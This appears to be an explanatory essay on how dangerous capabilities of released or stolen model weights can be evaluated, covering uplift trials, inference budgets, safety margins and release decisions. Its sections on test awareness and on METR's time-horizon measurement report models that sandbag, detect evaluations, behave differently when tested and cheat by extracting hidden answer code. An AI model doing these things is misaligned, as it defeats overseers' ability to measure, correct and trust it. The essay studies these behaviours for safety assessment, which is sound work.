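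Hong and colleagues published a laboratory trial of this kind in February 2026, with 153 novices and AI models from mid-2025. Of the novices who had the models, 5.2% completed the work, compared with 6.6% of those without. The groups were about equal in size, so these rates correspond to four people and five. The results show no sign of a large benefit, but so few people succeeded that even doubling the success rate would have added only about five successes.

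Written tests can show a much larger benefit from AI. Zhang cites another 2026 trial, by Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, in which novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions as novices with only internet search. The two trials used different tasks and participants, so their results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that novices who score much better on written tests with AI may do little better in a laboratory.

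An assessment of weights would need a different comparison from either trial. One group should have the modified model, which a holder would use, another the best open-weight model, and a third only ordinary internet search. The difference between the first two groups' results estimates how much the copy adds to what its holder could already get, and the difference between the first and third estimates how much the model adds to older tools. Such a trial would be expensive and would have to last long enough for participants to learn to use the model well.

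### Measures of AI research automation

The simplest tests of research ability give a model tasks that AI researchers have already done. In one test, OpenAI has a model reproduce code changes made by the company's employees, then runs hidden checks on the result. The gpt-oss models scored two percentage points below o4-mini, a closed model. PaperBench tests whether a model can reproduce published AI research from scratch, including writing the code and running the experiments.

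These tasks have known answers, so they don't test the ability to decide what to try, which is much of research. Chan and colleagues (2026) propose instead measuring automation inside AI companies, for example by tracking how researchers divide their time. That is closer to what matters, but like the developers' own thresholds, it measures what a model does for the company that made it.

An assessment for a particular holder could combine the two approaches. Evaluators could give the model open-ended research problems, limit its experiments to the chips the holder has, and compare its progress with that of human researchers under the same limit. The chips running the model would have to count toward that limit.

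### Spending and hardware

Evaluators can plot a model's scores against spending to find the lowest budget at which it reaches the required level, then compare that budget with the holder's. This is more useful than a single score, which doesn't show what a holder with more money could achieve. Zhang cites AISI research which found that models succeed more often at cyber tasks when they can use more tokens, and that earlier tests had underestimated attackers by allowing too few.

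The shape of the curve depends on how the holder spends the money. In the gpt-oss study, taking the most common answer from several copies of the model did not improve results on biology questions. Longer reasoning helped in mathematics, where the larger gpt-oss model's score on a difficult 2025 competition rose from 50% at its lowest reasoning setting to 93% at its highest.

Repeated attempts help if the holder can recognise a success. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. In practice a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the researchers used

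chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where a value of α below 1 means that each additional attempt helps less. With p = 10% and 12 attempts, the chance is 72% if α is 1 but only 31% if α is 0.5. From their results, the researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges. That many attempts would probably attract attention on a live system, though not on a private copy.

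Holders often compress models to fit their hardware, and compression can damage some abilities more than others. The evaluator should therefore repeat the important tests on the compressed version. This was largely unnecessary for gpt-oss because OpenAI released the models with most weights already compressed to about four bits. The larger model fits on one chip with 80 GB of memory, and the smaller, gpt-oss-20b, runs in 16 GB, which many home computers have.

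The two models give some idea of what survives on smaller hardware:

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 62.4% | 60.7% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 80.1% | 71.5% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 16.8% | 6.7% |

The smaller model is nearly as good at programming but has much less knowledge. If the same pattern holds for dangerous abilities, a model small enough to run on a home computer might still cross a threshold for cyberattacks but not one for biology. This is a guess, since OpenAI didn't run its worst-case training on the smaller model, and a browser could supply some of the missing knowledge.

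### Comparing with open models

A comparison with open-weight models can go out of date during the assessment as new models are released. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through, and both were good enough at biology to support OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss would add little. Evaluators should therefore state when they made the comparison and repeat it just before release.

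A fair comparison would also give every model the same further training, tools and budget. OpenAI didn't have the capacity to do this for its competitors' models. If several developers or a government institute maintained a shared public baseline, each developer wouldn't have to repeat the work.

Public studies as detailed as OpenAI's are hard to find for the open-weight releases of 2026. The model card for *Muse Glimmer 30B*, which Meta released in August, lists chemical and biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and rates the chemical and biological risk no higher than moderate. To apply such a rating to someone who holds the weights, one would need to know whether it still held after further training, and what the budget for that training was. The British and American governments assessed Kimi K3 independently, which was a real advance, but their assessment covered only cyberattacks.

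### One model and two holders

gpt-oss-120b makes a convenient worked example because OpenAI has published its size, hardware needs and test results. Take Zhang's graduate researcher first. With $1,000 they could rent an H100 for 400 hours, enough for more than three hours a day over four months, if they could set the model up. Training on the scale of OpenAI's study would cost at least a thousand times too much, so its results overstate what this person could achieve alone. They might still find a version that somebody else had improved.

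The gpt-oss model answers written questions well, but someone with graduate training already knows much of that material. It does worse than experts at working out why an experiment failed, which is where a relatively inexperienced scientist would probably need the most help. Other open-weight models had similar scores. On this evidence, gpt-oss doesn't take the researcher across the harm threshold. This judgement rests on written tests, and an uplift trial with people of similar training would be a better basis for it.

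The criminal group has only a week but at least $50,000. Renting an H100 for a week costs $420, so the group could rent about 119 and run a separate copy of gpt-oss on each. At S3, it has the skill to build tools around the model but not to retrain it.

In the simulated networks, OpenAI ran 30 attempts per test, and none succeeded unaided. This is less reassuring for a group with 119 chips than for one with a single chip, because the larger group can run more attempts. A model that succeeds in 1% of independent attempts has a 74% chance of failing all 30, but a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300, which the larger group could easily run. Testers assessing that group should therefore run hundreds of attempts, or at least state the lowest success rate they could have detected.

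Even so, gpt-oss probably doesn't take the group across the harm threshold. A real company would probably notice hundreds of failed break-ins, and OpenAI's simulated networks were simpler than real ones. Most successful break-ins would also fall far short of a catastrophe.

Replacing gpt-oss with Kimi K3 makes more difference to the group than to the researcher. Compressed to four bits, K3 would fit on 24 H100s, which together cost $60 an hour. The group could rent them for the whole week for about $10,000. The researcher's $1,000 would run out in under 17 hours, though they could instead pay a company that hosts the model for each answer they need.

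If K3's true success rate on AISI's 32-step attack is the one in ten seen in testing, and attempts are independent, the group would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Whether it could do the same to a real company depends on how closely AISI's simulation resembles a network with people defending it.

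## What the tests can and cannot show

Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step network attack once in ten attempts, which is enough to prove that it can do so on that network. GLM-5.2 never completed the attack, but that is much weaker evidence of what it can't do, because it might have succeeded with better tools or more tokens.

Barnett and Thiergart argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have got the most out of a model. In one benchmark they cite, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. When Google researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

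The software around a model still greatly affects its test results. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, with the benchmark's neutral software and 99.9% with specialised software.

A provider's safety filters can also hide what a model is able to do. The research firm SemiAnalysis tested 20 models on long professional tasks and blamed safety filters for the low scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. Without cybersecurity, biology and alignment, where the filters intervened, Astra rose from third place to first. A thief would take the weights without these filters, so those scores are a poor guide to what the stolen model could do.

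### How much a failure is worth

A model's failure on a dangerous-capability test is reassuring only under certain assumptions. The testers must have thought of every route to harm that an attacker could find. The test tasks must be ones that a model has to master before it can do the harm. The testers must also have drawn out at least as much of the model's ability as an attacker could. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that developers should publish and defend these assumptions, and that regulators should stop the development of a high-risk system if its developer can't justify them.

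Barnett and Thiergart accept that developers could in principle justify the assumptions behind the tests for misuse by people, because testers then only have to outdo the attackers. Testers of a hosted model have an advantage because they can fine-tune it and use a version that doesn't refuse, while the public has only monitored access. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this advantage disappears if the weights leak. A reassuring result for a hosted model may therefore not apply to a stolen copy.

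Someone who steals a model's weights could also work on the model for years, longer than most testers can. For its preliminary evaluation of Opus 5.5, METR had ten business days of access and used five tasks.

In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) suggest that developers stop looking for the absolute limit of a model's capabilities and instead ask what someone with given resources could get out of it in a given time. This question is more manageable, but Goemans and colleagues doubt that developers can anticipate everything people will do with a model.

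Failures can also count as evidence without proving anything. Let p be the probability, before testing, that a model has a dangerous ability, and d the chance that the testers would find the ability if it were there. After they fail to find it, the probability is:

p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + 1 − p]

Suppose the probability p that the model has the ability is 20% before testing, and the testers fail to find it. If they had an 80% chance d of finding the ability if it existed, the probability falls to 4.8%. If d was only 30%, it falls to 14.9%. A developer could estimate d by training a model to hide an ability and asking testers who don't know how it was hidden to recover it, although a deliberately hidden ability may be easier or harder to find than a natural one.

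### Models that recognise a test

The calculation assumes that a model tries equally hard in a test and in real use. A model might instead underperform in the test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

In 2025, OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research tested frontier models for sandbagging and other covert behaviour. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports sandbagging by frontier models in situations designed to make it useful to them. The two organisations also compared an early and a late version of a model from an experimental OpenAI training run. The share of samples in which the model's written reasoning mentioned being in a test rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. The run included no safety training, so training for general ability was apparently enough to produce the increase.

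A separate experiment with o3 showed that reasoning about being tested caused the model to take fewer covert actions. A model that behaves well in a test may therefore behave worse elsewhere. But Apollo Research also found that models often misjudged a test's purpose, and it didn't think the models of 2025 were capable of the most worrying kinds of scheming.

Later models recognise tests much more often. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November 2026 study by OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. They compared six models' behaviour in a test of whether a model respects warnings and in roughly similar real programming work. The models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

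Surprisingly, all six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. A likely reason is that many misidentified its purpose. When a model correctly inferred that it should respect warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% when it inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions. Awareness of testing can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, so evaluators can't correct for it by lowering every score.

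Open-weight models have also learned to detect safety tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the research lab Neo Research found this behavior in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of testing to nearly the American level within a few months.

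Most of this evidence concerns how models behave, whereas a capability threshold depends on what they are able to do. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was put in an environment where it could cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the environment was a benchmark. Mentioning the benchmark made the model cheat less often without removing its ability to cheat.

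Evaluators who have the weights can try to overcome sandbagging by training the model on examples of the task. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work for known software flaws but not for superhuman skills, because nobody could supply the examples. A thief would face the same difficulty, but a model that holds back only when it recognises a test is dangerous because it might work at full ability for the thief.

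OpenAI has treated sandbagging as a research category in its Preparedness Framework since April 2025, according to its *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*. Until evaluators can reliably detect sandbagging, they can at least report how often a model mentioned being tested and whether its scores differed when it did.

### Tests that run out of hard tasks

A test can also fail because the model is too good for it. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task it completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted these attempts:

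| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR considered none of these figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, as METR's earlier measurements suggested, that gap represents about 18 months of progress. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating didn't produce a robust figure either, because METR then had no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

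None of the three treatments is right for every threshold. A model that finds an answer key hasn't shown that it can do the research the task required, so an evaluator testing research ability should count this as a failure. But getting at hidden files is useful to an attacker, so an evaluator assessing a cyber threshold should record it as evidence of hacking ability, even though the model broke the rules.

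METR still concluded from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't reach OpenAI's Critical level for that capability. That is reasonable, but the trend can't show whether a model has jumped ahead of it, and threshold tests are most needed to detect such models.

Earlier measurements had much narrower ranges. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is less than five times the bottom. For Sol, the top is eight times the bottom when METR counts cheating as failure, and almost 900 times when it excludes cheating.

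The obvious remedy is to use harder tasks, and METR added some in November 2026. But harder tasks take people longer, so measuring human completion times costs more, and open-ended tasks have no answer key. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

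### Tasks that stand in for harm

Evaluators can't let a model help start a pandemic to find out whether it can, so they test it on safer tasks. How much the results show about the danger depends on how closely the task is connected to the harm. According to Barnett and Thiergart, a failure is reassuring only if the harm is impossible without the ability the task measures. For example, a model's failure to find mistakes in laboratory protocols is evidence that it isn't dangerous only if an attacker would need the model to find them, and an attacker who could hire a technician might not.

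Success on a test is worrying only if models that pass it can also do the real task, and often they can't. Some of METR's new tasks require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models most easily on work that a computer can check, and most benchmarks consist of such work.

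In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what models can do. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. In SemiAnalysis's test, the best agent completed only 12% of the tasks.

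Real office work is itself a proxy, however. Much of it is messy because it involves colleagues, unclear goals and old systems that the agent has to leave intact. Someone trying to break into a network has a clear goal and can discard failed attempts. Naam's evidence probably transfers better to a weapons project, which involves much unclear practical work, than to a cyberattack.

### Why a result expires

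Test results go out of date as people find better ways to use a model. A provider can respond by adding safeguards to a model it hosts, but not to a copy someone else has.

Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, divide these later improvements into three main kinds.

Inference gain comes from spending more computation on each answer. A new method of doing this let a four-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally better model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

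Systems gain comes from what people build around the model or add through specialised training. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to discover a zero-day. A good system can cost little compared with training a model, and once its design is public anyone can copy it. Someone who steals a model's weights could therefore benefit from tools that other people develop years later.

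Asset gain is the improvement in a model's performance that comes from something the original testers didn't have, such as classified data or special equipment. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training. Few groups have such assets, but the states most able to steal weights are among them. Testers outside government can't easily measure how much a weapons laboratory's private records would improve a model.

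Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the underlying model still limits what these methods can achieve. They agree that the model matters, and many of the best systems use frontier models. But they argue that as these methods spread, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the highest level still requires a frontier model.

A test result might expire quickly. Suppose a model would need ten times as much pre-training to reach a dangerous level. By Ord's rule of thumb, about 27 times as much inference would make up the difference. If the evaluators spent $100 per attempt, someone holding the weights would need about $2,700 per attempt, which is hardly an obstacle for a small number of attempts.

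A holder who couldn't increase the budget might wait for inference to get cheaper. If hardware improves 1.3 times a year, as mentioned earlier, a 27-fold fall in cost would take more than 12 years. If the holder could also use all the improvement in algorithms, it would take a little over two years. For fixed weights, the wait should be somewhere in between. Better tools would shorten the wait. If they were worth half an order of magnitude of pre-training, the holder would need only about five times the inference instead of 27 times.

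Spending more stops helping if the model's performance reaches a plateau. But a plateau seen during testing is weak protection, because it may come from the test method rather than the weights. If scores are still rising at the highest budget tested, the evaluator hasn't found the limit, and someone who holds the weights and has a larger budget has a good chance of doing better.

### How large a margin

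Because of these errors, developers need to act at a capability level below the one they consider dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart recommend setting red lines well below those that would be adequate if tests were reliable.

A safety margin for copied weights has to allow for what people might add later. If a developer expects someone with the weights to use 100 times as much inference computation as the testers did, that is equivalent under Ord's rule to 1.4 orders of magnitude more training computation. Adding half an order for better tools and half an order for errors in the test brings the margin to 2.4 orders. The developer should then publish only models no more capable than one trained with about 1/250 of the computation that would make a model dangerous.

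That is a very large margin. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, effective computing grows ninefold, so 2.4 orders of magnitude equal about two and a half years of progress. Open-weight models trail the closed frontier by only four to seven months, by the estimates given earlier. If the best closed models were just reaching a dangerous level, the best open-weight models would already be well inside the margin. A developer with a smaller margin would have to assume that whoever holds the weights will make less progress with them, or accept more risk.

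A model can have a smaller margin while it stays hosted, because the provider can respond to new methods. But thieves can steal the weights as soon as they exist, before testing is finished. The developer therefore has to base security decisions on a forecast of what the model will be able to do.

Developers usually watch for precursors, weaker abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart describe how this can fail. A model may gain the dangerous ability so soon after the precursor that no test falls between them, or one underlying improvement may produce both at once. Testing more often would help only in the first case.

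### The cost of each error

An evaluator can make two mistakes, treating a dangerous model as safe or a safe one as dangerous. A simple rule for weighing them is to act when

p × L > C

where p is the probability that a copy crosses the harm threshold, L the loss if it does, and C the cost of acting. Dividing C by L gives the probability at which it becomes worthwhile to act.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to withhold a model's weights, which would cost it and its potential users $2 billion. It started with a 20% probability that the model was dangerous, and its testers found nothing. The decision then depends on how good the testers were and how large the loss would be:

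| Assumed loss | Withhold if p exceeds | If testers had an 80% chance of finding the danger (p = 4.8%) | If they had a 30% chance (p = 14.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 10% | Publish | Withhold |
| $200 billion | 1% | Withhold | Withhold |
| $10 trillion | 0.02% | Withhold | Withhold |

Testing changes the decision only for the smallest loss. For a loss of $200 billion, which would count as severe harm in OpenAI's framework, the testers would need about a 96% chance of finding the danger before their failure to find it justified publication. For $10 trillion, they would need a 99.92% chance, which nobody could credibly claim for a test of a frontier model. The argument is then mainly about how large the loss could be and how likely the danger was before testing. If the loss includes human extinction, almost any probability seems to justify almost any cost, and the rule gives little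 guidance.

The example also assumes that withholding the weights prevents the whole loss. If other developers will soon publish equally capable models, withholding them might prevent only a share s of it, and the condition becomes p × s × L > C. With s at 10% and a loss of $200 billion, the developer should withhold the weights only if p exceeds 10%. The testers' skill matters again, because only a failure by the better team would now justify publication. The cost C also falls, because users lose less if they can get a similar model elsewhere.

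The expected loss from theft also depends on the chance that someone steals the weights. If that chance is 5%, p is 4.8% and L is $200 billion, the expected loss is $480 million. Security that prevented the theft would be worth up to that much, even though the model is probably harmless.

The rule requires only a probability that a model is dangerous, not proof. This is less strict than Barnett and Thiergart's proposal to halt development when a developer can't justify its assumptions. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) takes a similar approach to AI regulation in general. It proposes that assessors base the evidence they require on how severe an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and what the alternatives are. It recommends an independent assessor when the consequences are severe or an institution has reasons to prefer one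 answer. Both conditions apply to a company deciding whether its own model is too dangerous to publish.

### Acting before the evidence is clear

Barnett wants governments to act early because they can't recall a dangerous model and may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. If a restricted model turns out to be harmless, they can lift the restriction.

Something like this may have happened with one of Anthropic's thresholds, a doubling of the usual rate of AI progress. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at the company was about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Only about six weeks earlier, the documentation for Opus 5.5 had put the acceleration at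 1.5 times or more.

The range includes values on both sides of the threshold, and Anthropic redacted some of the findings behind METR's conclusions, so outsiders can't determine whether the threshold has been crossed. But people can measure a rate of progress only after the progress has happened, so a threshold based on that rate will always give late warning, which supports Barnett's argument.

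The opposing case is that governments would give up real benefits because of weak evidence. Limits on open-weight models would also affect defenders, such as Hugging Face when it investigated its break-in. Restrictions may be hard to lift, because officials would have to prove a model harmless, which no test can do. If Naam is right that benchmarks exaggerate what models can do, adding a large safety margin would restrict models that are far from dangerous.

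Evidence on the benefits of open-weight models is also thin. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what advanced ones add to the economy, so they looked at related fields. One estimate valued open science at €65–95 billion a year for the European Union, and another put open-source software's long-run contribution at about 2.2% of national GDP. These figures cover far more than language models. Withholding one frontier model would lose only the benefits it offers beyond those of models people can already download.

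Özcan and colleagues propose releasing models in stages, with full openness only after credible evidence that people can manage the risks. If "credible" means proof that a dangerous ability is absent, no capable model could qualify. A developer could instead host a model for several months before publishing its weights. Users would find new tools and methods while the developer could still respond. This delay would sacrifice far fewer of the benefits of openness than a permanent ban, but it wouldn't reveal what a state could do with private data.

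Much of what Barnett recommends is less burdensome than restricting models. He wants governments to track and monitor chips, require companies to report capabilities and incidents, and protect whistleblowers. He presents these measures as a way to keep the option of restraint, and they would still allow people to publish weights. Even a small probability of a large loss could justify them. A ban on publishing a particular model needs stronger evidence because its burdens begin immediately.
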